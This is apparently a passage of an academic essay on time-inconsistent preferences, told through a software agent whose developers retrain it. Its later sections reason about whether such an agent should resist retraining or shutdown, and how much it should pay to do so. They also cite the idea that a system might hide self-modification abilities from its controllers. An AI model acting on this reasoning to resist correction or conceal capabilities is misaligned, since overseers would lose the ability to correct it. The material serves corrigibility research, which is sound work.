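Even with a common scale, the result depends on the weights. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this makes the theory much less useful in practice than Pettigrew hopes. She discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities. He wants to sign now, but he knows that by the time he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. The formula recommends signing if his present self has enough weight, and not signing if his retired self does. Pettigrew's account of rationality requires only that the weights sum to 1.

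Pettigrew knows this, and he devotes the second part of his book to reasons for choosing some weights over others. One is that we may care more about selves who are psychologically closer to us because they share more of our memories and values. This supports Fernando's decision to sign. Burri then imagines Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit her money to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least as reasonable for her to give more weight to her retired self, whose values are morally better.

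Pettigrew's theory can allow this too, by adding moral quality to the considerations that affect the weights. But a theory that allows either answer doesn't help Fernanda choose. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could offer much more practical guidance. That may be true, but it means that resolving the conflict depends mostly on whatever determines the weights.

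David Strohmaier (2021), reviewing the book in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, thinks Pettigrew gives too little space to higher-order utilities, which represent how much a person values having certain values. The complaint is reasonable, because these attitudes could help to set the weights. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness above everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. This gives him a reason to give weight to a more frivolous future self. Fernando may have no such reason in the case of the retired man with his portraits. But as with George's proposal about second-order preferences, this helps only if the higher-order attitudes don't change too.

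The weights may themselves change over time. Suppose the software agent always gives a weight of 3/4 to the preferences it has at the time of choice and 1/4 to those of the other time. On the table's original scale, before retraining it scores the full model at 8.5, the small model at 5.25 and the database at 2.5. After retraining, it scores the database at 7.5, the full model at 5.5 and the small model at 3.75. The agent is therefore time-inconsistent again, although its weighted averages conflict less than its original preferences did.

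Pettigrew accepts that the weights will often change in this way. He argues that someone choosing for other people has to consider their interests but not the weights they would use themselves, and that the same is true of one's other selves. This position is consistent, but it makes his account a theory of how to choose at a given moment. It doesn't give the agent one ranking to use both before and after its preferences change.

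### Having a ranking and having authority

An overall ranking, in the sense that matters here, must have authority over the preferences of every time, so that the software agent has reason to follow it even when its current preferences oppose it. Finding such a ranking is much harder than just putting the agent's options in some order. Alphabetical order would do for that, and adding the columns with equal weights gives an ordering that at least depends on what the agent wants. Neither Arrow's theorem nor the problem of common scales rules out either method.

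Arbitrary choices can undermine that authority. If the database wins only because someone tripled a column, the agent can reasonably ask why it should follow that total. The objection doesn't apply to the full climate model's lead over the small one, which holds in any units and with any weights, as long as both projects use the same ones. But dominance across times already implied that lead, and dominance doesn't settle the choice between the full model and the database.

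The other threat is that a self may not care about the group. Pettigrew offers an analogy that might explain why it should. He thinks that if only one member of a group could make decisions at a time, and the role passed from one member to the next, whoever held it would have an obligation to consider what the others want, simply because the others couldn't act. An agent's selves are in a similar position, since the power to choose passes from each to the next over time.

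The analogy is a good reason for a person to care about their future self. But it doesn't determine how much weight to give selves at other times, so it can't select one ordering. It also rests on what people owe one another, and it is unclear whether a software agent owes anything to the goals it had before retraining. With equal weights on the table's original scale, the full climate model has the higher total, but the retrained agent will prefer the database. Unless retraining leaves it with some concern for its earlier goals, it won't see the higher total as a reason to build the climate model.

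## Planning with a future self who will disagree

The retrained agent will decide how to use any computing time it finds next month, however the software agent ranks its options this month. Today's agent therefore has to plan for a successor that will prefer the protein database. Economists first studied this problem in connection with saving. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a person who decides today how to spread his spending over the rest of his life. Strotz concludes that if the person can reconsider the plan later, he generally won't keep to it, even if he was right about his future desires and income.

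### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Robert Pollak, who developed Strotz's ideas in 1968, distinguished naive people, who don't foresee that they will change their plans, from sophisticated people, who do. Peter Hammond later illustrated the difference with a potential addict, who would most like to try a drug and then stop. If he is naive, he tries it and becomes addicted, whereas a sophisticated person realises that he wouldn't stop, so he never tries it. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another possibility, resolute choice, in which the person tries the drug and stops as planned.

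A naive agent finds the plan it currently most prefers and takes the first step. At the next step, it does the same with the preferences it has then. If the software agent chooses naively, it saves its computing time for the full climate model, but next month it builds the database, which is worth 0 by its original preferences. To choose this way, the agent would have to ignore what it knows about its retraining.

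A sophisticated agent starts from the last choice and works backwards, a method called backward induction. If the software agent saves its time, its last choice will be between the database and the full model, and it will build the database. Saving its time therefore won't lead to the full model, so the agent builds the small model today.

A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even after coming to prefer a different one. It saves its time this month and builds the full model next month.

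| Procedure | This month | Next month | Utility now | Utility after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Saves | Builds the database | 0 | 10 |
| Sophisticated | Builds the small model | No time left | 6 | 3 |
| Resolute | Saves | Builds the full model | 10 | 4 |

The resolute agent's result scores higher than the sophisticated agent's in both columns, by 10 to 6 and by 4 to 3. The sophisticated agent predicts its own behaviour correctly and makes the best choice given that prediction, but it ends up with a result it likes less at both times. Unlike the weighted sum, this comparison doesn't need a common scale. The naive agent does worst by its earlier preferences and best by its later ones, so its naivety is bad for it only by its earlier preferences.

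Hu and Zhou show how a naive agent could become sophisticated through experience. It faces the same problem repeatedly, observes what it does, and plans its next attempt assuming it will do the same again at every later step. Each round corrects its behaviour at least one step further back from the end, so with T decisions it needs at most T − 1 rounds. The software agent makes two decisions, so one round would be enough. If it had seen an earlier version of itself save its time and then build a database, it would build the small model.

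### Why the retrained agent should keep the plan

Suppose the agent has saved its time and its developers have retrained it. It can now build a database that it values at 10 or a climate model that it values at 4. Why should it build the climate model?

In *Connections* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from his 1990 book, McClennen calls resolute choice a "pragmatically defensible solution" to dynamic inconsistency. Applied to the software agent, his argument is that the retrained agent has computing time only because its predecessor saved it. If the predecessor had expected the retrained agent to build the database, it would have built the small model instead, which is worth 3 to the retrained agent. An agent that keeps its plans gets results worth 10 to it before retraining and 4 after, while an agent known to break them gets 6 and then 3.

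The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains how McClennen and David Gauthier turn this into a theory of rationality. In their view, a rational agent deliberates in whichever way best serves its concerns, even if that way sometimes leads it to choose an action that doesn't serve them best. They apply the theory to a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you don't have to drink it to keep the money. Most people would drink it for a million dollars, but you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to, so it is hard to form the intention. A resolute person can form it, and gets the money. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that rationality requires this person to drink the toxin.

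Many philosophers find that conclusion absurd, and their objection also applies to the retrained agent. Just as the money is already in the bank by the afternoon, the predecessor has already saved the time by next month. It did so because of what it expected the retrained agent to do, and nothing the retrained agent does now can change that. The retrained agent is choosing between outcomes worth 10 and 4, and the outcome worth 3 is no longer possible.

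McClennen could reply that if the predecessor predicts well, an agent that reasons this way will never find any saved time. That is true, and it gives today's agent a good reason to want a resolute successor. But it is a reason to be disposed to act resolutely, and the retrained agent could accept it and still ask why it should act resolutely now.

Dominance across times doesn't answer that question either, because the retrained agent can build the database without violating it.

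Resolute choice is also harder to defend for this agent than for the person with the toxin. That person still wants the money when the time comes to drink, so the policy that brought it still serves something they care about. By the retrained agent's preferences, the policy of keeping plans gains it 1 (4 instead of 3), whereas breaking the plan gains it 6. McClennen's book is also mainly about agents whose way of evaluating options doesn't fit expected utility theory, and who can be time-inconsistent without any change in their tastes, like Hu and Zhou's gambler. The encyclopedia entry concentrates on agents whose choices serve some lasting concern badly, and it allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for an agent changed so much that it has no lasting concern.

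Michael Bratman's version of resoluteness gives less support to the full model. He thinks a rational planner should consider how she will see things once the plan is complete. Suppose someone plans to save for retirement but is tempted each month to spend the money. If she gives in every month, she will regret it when she retires, so she has a reason to keep to the plan. The retrained agent's new preferences are not a passing temptation, and if they last, it will be satisfied with the database and would have regretted building the climate model. In later work, Bratman suggests that when rationality requires someone to keep to a plan, she may also be under rational pressure to change her current preferences to fit it. For the software agent, that would mean undoing part of its retraining.

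Resolve also has to survive the retraining. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, Adrian Piper argues that carrying out an earlier commitment requires more basic capacities for evaluation and memory. A retrained agent might not remember the plan, or might remember it but no longer tend to keep plans.

The retraining could instead leave the agent caring about keeping its plans for its own sake. The later column would then be incomplete, because building the full model would also satisfy this concern. If the concern were worth more than 6 on the later scale, the retrained agent would prefer to build the full model, and its preferences would no longer conflict with the plan. Resolute choice is therefore a distinct procedure only when the agent acts against its preferences even after they account for everything it cares about. It is hard to see what would move the agent to do this, or why it should.

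### When plans conflict

An agent that can't rely on its resolve needs to know when its plans will fall apart. *Time Consistent Discounting*, by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, answers this for agents that always care about the same rewards but may change how much weight they give to rewards at different times. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward that arrives at time t. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each time k, there is a number αₖ such that

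d(k, t) = αₖ d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

To keep to its plans, the agent can scale all its weights up or down together, but it can't change the ratio between the weights of any two future dates. Suppose the agent gives times 2 and 3 weights of 1/2 and 1/3 at time 1, then weights of 1 and 1/2 at time 2. The ratio has changed from 3:2 to 2:1. If the agent can have a reward of 5 at time 2 or 8 at time 3, it first plans to wait, because 8/3 is more than 5/2. When time 2 arrives, it takes the 5, because 8/2 is only 4. The main idea of the proof is that a similar pair of rewards exists for any change in the ratio.

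The theorem allows weights that depend on the calendar date. Strotz gives the example of someone who looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. The date won't matter more to him as it approaches, unless he also discounts it for being far away. Similarly, an artificial agent is time-consistent if it cares equally about every reward until a fixed retirement date and about none after it, but not if it always looks the same number of steps ahead. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give their model agents a fixed lifetime for this reason. They call time inconsistency an artefact of bad planning, because the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. That describes the naive agent well, but a sophisticated agent's preferences at different times can conflict even though it anticipates its actions correctly.

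The theorem doesn't cover the software agent because retraining changes the rewards themselves, but a corresponding condition applies. The agent's present and later plans will agree in every possible choice, including choices between lotteries, only if its later utilities are its present ones multiplied by a positive number, possibly with a constant added. No such change turns 10, 6 and 0 into 4, 3 and 10.

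Small violations of Lattimore and Hutter's condition, such as rounding errors in an otherwise consistent agent, do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm to a naive agent by how much value it loses according to its first set of weights. Apart from a small allowance for the remote future, this loss is at most the sum of the changes from each set of weights to the next, plus the difference between the first set and the last.

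Large violations of time consistency can be disastrous. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward of 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent cares equally about the current step and the next one, and not at all about later steps. At the first step it prefers 2/3 at the next step to 1/2 now, so it waits. At the second step it prefers 3/4 at the next to 2/3 now, so it waits again. It always plans to stop at the next step but never does, so it collects nothing. An agent that discounts by 10 per cent per step would wait twice and then take the 3/4.

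### Playing against one's later selves

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent that knows it is time-inconsistent could treat its choices as a game with a separate player for each step. In their example, the first player gives weights of 2, 1 and 2 to rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3, while the second player gives weights of 3 and 1 to steps 2 and 3. The first player can stop at once for a reward of 4, which is worth 8 to it, or go on. If it goes on, it receives 1 and the second player chooses how to continue:

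- **Rewards of 3 and then 0:** the whole sequence is worth 2 + 3 = 5 to the first player, and the remaining rewards are worth 9 to the second.
- **Rewards of 1 and then 3:** the whole sequence is worth 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 to the first player, and the remaining rewards are worth 3 + 3 = 6 to the second.

The first player stops and takes 8, because if it went on, the second player would choose the rewards of 3 and 0, which would leave the first player with 5. The first player would go on if it could count on getting 9.

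Backward induction needs a last step to start from. An agent that might go on forever has none, so it isn't obvious that a sophisticated plan exists. Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always at least one, in the form of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a policy under which, in any situation, no player could do better by changing its own action while the others keep to the policy. They assume that the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations, that rewards are bounded, and that rewards far enough in the future stop mattering. To prove the result, they cut the game off at later and later dates, find an equilibrium for each shortened game, and show that some sequence of these equilibria converges to one for the whole game.

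They call following such a policy "arguably rational", and one good reason for their caution is that there may be several equilibria. In the same environment, the agent that never stopped has exactly two. It can plan to stop at every odd-numbered step, and so collect 1/2 at the first, or at every even-numbered step, and so collect 2/3 at the second. Under the odd-numbered plan, the first player stops because waiting would delay the reward until the third step, which it doesn't care about. Both plans are equilibria because no player does better by deviating if it expects the others to follow the plan.

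In this case the first player can choose the plan worth 2/3 because it moves first. But Lattimore and Hutter say researchers have hardly studied how players should choose between equilibria in general, and they recommend avoiding the problem by using time-consistent discounting. This is reasonable advice for someone designing an agent, but it doesn't help an agent whose developers are about to change its preferences.

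An equilibrium can also be bad for every player. In the software agent's only equilibrium, it builds the small climate model, and it would build the database if it saved its time. Both of its selves would prefer the full model to the small one, but neither can get the full model by changing only its own action.

Making an option worse can therefore help both players. In the game with weights, suppose the second player's tempting reward of 3 falls to 1. The second player now prefers the rewards of 1 and then 3, by 6 to 3. The first player can predict this, so it goes on and gets 9 instead of 8. The second player gets 6 instead of the 0 it would have got if the first player had stopped. An agent that always maximised by a single set of weights could never respond this way, because making one result of going on worse can't make going on more attractive to it. Lattimore and Hutter use a version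 of this case to prove that sophisticated planning can't always be reproduced by maximising with some other discounting.

Foresight sometimes makes no difference to what an agent does. Pollak found that naive and sophisticated people save the same amount if the value of their spending rises with its logarithm. Suppose someone has 66 units of food for three days and weights the days 1, 1/2 and 1/3. With logarithmic value, her best plan is to divide the food in proportion to the weights, eating 36, 18 and 12 units. On the second day she weights the two remaining days 1 and 1/2, so she divides the remaining 30 units into 20 and 10.

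A sophisticated person would foresee that division and dislike it, but she would still eat 36 units on the first day, because with logarithmic value the division reduces value for her by the same amount however much food she leaves. The naive and the sophisticated person both eat 36, 20 and 10 units, as would someone whose weights were always in those proportions. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) calls preferences effectively consistent when naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same plan and unchanging tastes could also explain it, and gives sufficient conditions for this. The software agent's preferences are not effectively consistent, since its naive and sophisticated plans already differ in the first month.

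### Precommitment and its price

An agent may want to remove some of its later options, or make them worse, if doing so can help. Strotz calls this precommitment. He took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up. Schelling's *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* describes Christmas savings plans, in which bank customers committed to weekly deposits until a date in November. Strotz thinks such plans are often hard to justify by their low returns. They make more sense if the customer is giving up interest to stop herself from spending the money.

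Suppose the software agent could lock its saved time so that its successor could use it only for the full climate model. Without the lock, a sophisticated agent can secure at best the small model, which it values at 6. With the lock it can secure 10, so by its present preferences it should be willing to give up anything worth less than 4 for the lock. If operating the lock used computing time and so reduced the full model's value to 8 now and 3.5 after retraining, the lock would still be worth using, and both selves would still prefer the result to the small model. A resolute agent would get the full model's original value, 10 now and 4 after retraining, without needing a lock.

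Instead of removing the database from its successor's options, the agent could set a penalty for building it. The successor will value the database 6 more than the full model, so the penalty would have to be worse than a loss of 6 on the successor's scale. If the penalty worked, the successor would never incur it. But the agent would need to know what its successor will mind losing, because a penalty that seems severe today might not matter to it after retraining.

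Strotz thinks uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities keeps people from precommitting more often. The same uncertainty could make a lock less useful to the software agent. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that retraining will leave its preferences as they are. Saving without a lock is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 by its present preferences, which is better than the small model, and the lock adds only 2. Now suppose there is also a 25 per cent chance that a project worth 20 by its present preferences will become available next month, and that the lock would rule this project out. Saving without the lock is then worth 0.8 × (0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10) = 10. The lock guarantees the same amount, so the agent gains nothing from it.

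Precommitment lets the earlier agent get its way, but it doesn't show that the earlier preferences deserve to prevail. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers. The oldest controls the income from an estate, and each year the oldest dies and the next brother takes over. The current head of the family can set up a trust that his successors can't revoke, or he can be especially generous to his favourites while he still can. Building the small climate model is like being generous, and locking the computing time is like setting up the trust. Strotz says an outsider who wants to respect the family's wishes has no obvious way to decide which brother to listen to. Someone deciding whether to enforce the software agent's lock after its retraining has the same problem, as did the Russian nobleman's wife.

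Preventing the retraining would also protect the climate model, but that raises the separate question of whether an agent should resist changes to its preferences.

### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

An agent whose preferences reverse can lose money to anyone who trades with it at the right times. Suppose it owns y and has 100 credits. It prefers x to y by more than a credit, so it pays a trader 1 credit to swap y for x. Then its preference reverses, and it pays another credit to swap back. It now has y and 98 credits. If it cares only about what it has at the end, it is worse off by both its earlier and later preferences than if it had kept y and all 100 credits.

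This resembles the series of swaps that loses money for an agent with intransitive preferences. But that agent has all its preferences at once, so it could discover the problem by thinking about what it wants now. The agent that trades x and y has a sensible ranking on each date, and the circle appears only when we combine the rankings from both dates.

The loss alone does not show that the agent is irrational. If one owner of a house pays to have a wall removed and the next pays to have it rebuilt, neither has made a mistake. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives a similar example about democracies. A country's preferences change when power changes hands, and successive governments can in effect bring it back to where it started. Bales suggests that democracies survive this because exploitation does them little harm or because democracy has benefits that outweigh the harm.

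The two swaps may even be a good bargain. If having x for a month was worth more than 2 credits to the agent, it has rented x. We can call the 2 credits a loss only if our description of the outcomes includes that month.

If the month with x was worth nothing, the agent chose naively and can fairly be criticized only if it could have foreseen the reversal but ignored it. Otherwise it was unlucky. Strotz sees nothing "patently irrational" in a person's conflict with his later self, but he adds that a rational person must take the conflict into account.

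Foresight prevents this particular loss. A sophisticated agent knows that if it buys x today, it will pay to get y back. It therefore refuses the first swap, which would eventually leave it with y and 98 credits instead of y and 100.

But a trader can also profit from an agent's foresight. Suppose the agent has x and 100 credits. It prefers x now but knows that its preference will reverse and that it will then pay 1 credit to swap x for y, leaving it with y and 99 credits. The trader offers to cancel that future swap for 1 credit today. The agent pays, because it now prefers x and 99 credits to y and 99. But both now and later, it would prefer x and 100 credits to x and 99. A resolute agent would have refused both offers and kept x and all its money. The sophisticated agent paid for a precommitment that it needed only because the trader was going to offer the swap. The encyclopedia entry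 cites similar arguments by Wlodek Rabinowicz and Tom Dougherty about preferences that are intransitive at a single time. In those arguments, an agent loses money even though it correctly anticipates every offer.

It is unclear how much a real agent should do to avoid such losses. Bales points out that an agent loses nothing unless someone actually exploits it, and that an exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have something suitable to trade. Such a person might find it easier to cheat the agent in another way, for instance by giving it false information. Becoming immune to exploitation also has drawbacks. Bales imagines an AI system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that removes the cycle in its successor by making it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, spending money on an outcome the original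 system considers worse.

The agent with x and y faces a similar cost. It could protect itself by keeping one of its two rankings permanently. It would refuse to pay for y if it kept the earlier ranking, and it would never pay for x if it adopted the later one now. Either policy would save it the 2 credits, so the threat of exploitation gives it a reason to have a stable ranking but no reason to choose one over the other.

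## Whether to resist, allow or ignore a change of objective

So far the software agent has had no say in whether its developers retrain it. Suppose it can prevent the retraining, but only by giving something up. If it is sophisticated, it expects that before being retrained it would build the small climate model, which it values at 6. Without the retraining, it could save its computing time and build the full model, which it values at 10. It should therefore be willing to give up anything worth less than 4 to prevent the retraining. A naive agent would give up nothing, because it expects to build the full model either way.

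The agent valued the lock on its saved time at the same amount. It objects to the retraining only because its successor would spend that time on a database, so if it could lock the time without giving anything up, it would have no reason to resist.

### The case for keeping one's goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all AI systems that choose rationally would protect their utility functions from modification. The argument has three steps:

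1. An agent evaluates a proposed change to its utility function by the utility function it has now.
2. A successor with a different utility function will usually do less to bring about what the agent now values.
3. So the agent will usually expect a better result if it keeps its utility function, and will act to keep it.

A later version, Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a chess robot that would resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. The same reasoning allows exceptions. A very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones if it would otherwise be destroyed.

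Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a theorem. In their model, an agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. They compare three ways of evaluating a plan.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Prediction of its later actions | Attitude to changing its utility function |
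|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference | Seeks a function that is easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | The present one | It will go on acting as it would now | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | It will act on whatever function it then has | Avoids harmful changes |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent submits the command, much as a version of the software agent might choose to value idle computing time at 1,000. The realistic agent doesn't, because afterwards it would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well whatever it does to its utility function, so it has no reason to submit the command or to avoid it, and might damage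 itself by accident.

The theorem concerns a realistic agent whose first policy is the best one by its first utility function, u₁. Every later version of the agent will also choose the best actions by u₁ in every situation it actually reaches. To see why, suppose the agent considers a successor that would choose worse by u₁ after some possible observation. That observation has a nonzero probability, so this successor has a lower expected score than one that keeps the original policy. Since the agent can always keep that policy, it never picks the worse successor. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, such as to run faster.

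Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but for an agent that changes itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. The later theorem is stronger because it covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

### What the argument assumes

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- **A present standard:** the agent scores the whole future by the utility function it has when it chooses.
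- **Foresight:** it correctly predicts how a change would affect its later actions.
- **No interest in the change itself:** its utility function scores what happens in the world, and gives no weight to which utility function the agent has.
- **No side effects:** a change of utility function affects the world only through the agent's later actions.
- **Knowledge and control:** the agent knows which of its actions would change it, and it can choose any change or none.

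The theorem's first assumption is that an agent chooses by its present preferences, so the theorem can't be an argument for choosing that way. Someone who thinks an agent should give weight to its later preferences will deny that the agent ought to be a realistic agent in this sense.

Omohundro recognised that an agent might want to change its objective if other agents would notice. For example, an agent may be vulnerable to blackmail because it would rather pay than suffer the threatened harm. If it visibly acquired a strong dislike of giving in, a blackmailer would have less reason to threaten it. The theorem doesn't apply here because the change has a side effect on the blackmailer's behaviour.

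The model also covers only the changes an agent makes to itself, but Everitt and colleagues expect a realistic agent to resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. This extension is reasonable, since the agent would expect the same loss whoever made the change, but whether it resists will depend on how much it would have to give up to do so. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent that learns its values through updates to its utility function may turn itself into one that no longer learns.

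Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that has abandoned a goal isn't failing to take a necessary means to anything it still wants. This seems right for an agent that stops caring, but it is less convincing for the software agent, which has to decide this month whether to prevent a change next month. The agent still wants the full climate model this month, and it will lose that model if it allows the retraining.

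In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what instrumental rationality would lead an agent to do if its intrinsic desires were selected at random. He finds that the agent would be biased towards preserving its desires. This supports the direction of Omohundro's claim, but a bias can be small, and other considerations can outweigh it.

### An agent with a reason to change itself

An agent that discounts the future hyperbolically seems to be an exception, because it may want a new utility function. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, by James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, discusses this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system with abilities as broad as a person's.

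Suppose such a system gives a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday it will have to choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it prefers the 30. On Tuesday the values are 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the system could change its weights on Monday to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the values are again 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, and the system waits. Each calendar date now keeps the weight it had on Monday, which meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. By Monday's weights, the system should be willing to give up to 2 for the change. The system changes its formula to keep its ranking, so this isn't really an exception to Omohundro's argument.

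Miller and Yampolskiy think the system can't be content to let its later self choose differently. If it preferred its future preferences, they say, those would already be its present preferences, and there would be no inconsistency. An agent can't rank the same two outcomes in opposite ways at once, but it can want the 30 and also want its later self to be free to decide, just as a parent can disagree with a grown child's choice without wanting to prevent it. If the second preference is stronger, the system will leave its weights alone. Miller and Yampolskiy allow for something like this when they say a system might dislike modifying itself.

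They give several other reasons why the system might not change its weights:

- Its creators may have made this impossible.
- It may be able to bind its later self in another way, even by making that self less intelligent or less well informed, so that it defers to the earlier plan.
- It may want to hide its ability to modify itself from the people who control it.
- It may have something more urgent to do.

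Their last reason comes from physics. The new weights depend on elapsed time, and under relativity less time passes for a fast-moving system, so a later self could alter its weights by travelling fast. This is far-fetched, but the weakness it illustrates is real, because a later self may be able to manipulate whatever quantity its preferences depend on.

Miller and Yampolskiy also claim that if an AGI's utility function emerged unpredictably, it would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. That doesn't follow, because training might favour a few kinds of discounting over all the others. As they point out, an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. Their advice that programmers choose time-consistent preferences where possible doesn't depend on the claim. But that advice wouldn't help the software agent,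 whose preferences change because its developers retrain it.

### Planning as if the objective will last

Developers who want to be able to correct an agent need it not to resist a change to its objective, even when resisting would serve its current objective. One solution is to design the agent to plan as a naive agent does, as if its objective will not change.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that learn to maximise a reward function their users can revise. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t and Θₜ the reward function in force at that step. A standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, so it can gain by altering Θₜ. An alternative agent maximises, at step k, the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), which scores every future state by the reward function in force at step k.

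That removes the incentive to adopt an easier reward function. But the agent still has to predict future states. It can take into account that its later actions will follow later reward functions, or it can plan as if it will keep following its current one.

The paper's example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also reach two switches that set the reward for each rock and each diamond to +1 or −1. Three kinds of agent behave differently:

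- **A standard agent** sets both switches to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds.
- **An agent that considers the effect of a new reward function on its later actions** leaves the switches alone, avoids the user, and collects rocks.
- **An agent that ignores this effect** also leaves the switches alone but has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

If its developers designed the software agent to ignore changes to its objective, it would save its computing time, let them retrain it, and then build the database. That result is worth 0 by its present utilities, and the developers get what they want only because the agent plans badly by its own standard. It need not believe anything false, though. The 2016 paper notes that an agent could accurately predict how it will change and still leave the change out of the calculation it uses to choose.

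This design has two drawbacks. The agent may work on something it will later undo, as when it fills the goal area with rocks and then has to clear them to make room for diamonds. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice of design should depend on whether it matters more to guard against accidents or to let the user make changes.

Their guarantee also assumes that the reward function scores only states of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption can fail if other agents can inspect the reward function. The agent may then want to alter the function to persuade them that it will cooperate.

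Developers may not always choose between these designs deliberately. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the learning algorithm affects which design results. Some versions of SARSA, which evaluates an action by what the agent actually does next, may produce agents that take changes into account. Q-learning, which evaluates it by the best action available next, may produce agents that ignore them.

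### Compensating an agent for the change

Another approach lets the agent foresee the change but arranges its rewards so that it has nothing to gain or lose. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe an agent that first maximises a reward function R and later switches to another, R′. At the moment of the switch it receives a single extra reward:

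C = V\*(R) − V(R′)

V\*(R) is the highest total reward the agent could expect under the old reward function if it kept pursuing it. V(R′) is the total it expects under the new one, given what it will do. The agent maximises R′ + C, where C = V\*(R) − V(R′). Before the switch, V(R′) cancels out and leaves V\*(R), so the agent does whatever is best by R. After the switch, it has already received C and can't change it, so it does whatever is best by R′.

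For the software agent, R is the column of present utilities and R′ is the column of later ones:

| Choice this month | V\*(R) | V(R′) | Compensation | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the time | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Build the small climate model | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The agent saves its time and expects a total of 10. It would also expect 10 if nobody retrained it, so it won't give up anything to prevent the retraining or bring it about. Next month it builds the database. It acts exactly as a naive agent would, but without making a wrong prediction.

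The method doesn't need a common scale for the two columns, because the compensation cancels whatever the later column contains. If we triple the later utilities, V(R′) rises to 30, the compensation falls to −20, and the total is still 10. But the compensation makes the agent willing to change its objective without giving any reason to think the new one is better.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the method with a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot is supposed to give wristbands to visitors who are old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half the visitors are old enough, and their looks match their true status two times in three. A person checks 1 per cent of visitors at random, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake this reveals. The robot can expect about 0.50 per visitor if it gives wristbands only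 to those who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everybody, so it gives them to everybody. With the compensation, its earnings at the bar no longer affect what it does at the door, so there it only minimises the penalty. The penalty averages 1/300 per visitor if the robot judges by looks and 1/200 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it judges by looks.

The same idea can make an agent indifferent to being switched off. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists requirements that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button and otherwise do its normal job. It should have no incentive to prevent or cause a button press. *Human Control* (2023) describes how the compensation has to be tuned to remove both incentives, since the agent will avoid shutdown if it receives too little and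 seek it if it receives too much.

One of the known weaknesses of compensation is that the agent has no reason to keep it. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that an agent could delete C without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest subtracting slightly less than V(R′), so that the agent would lose a little by deleting C. With the software agent's numbers, subtracting 99 per cent of V(R′) would raise its expected total with retraining to 10.1. The agent would then have a small reason to keep the compensation, but also a small reason to get itself retrained.

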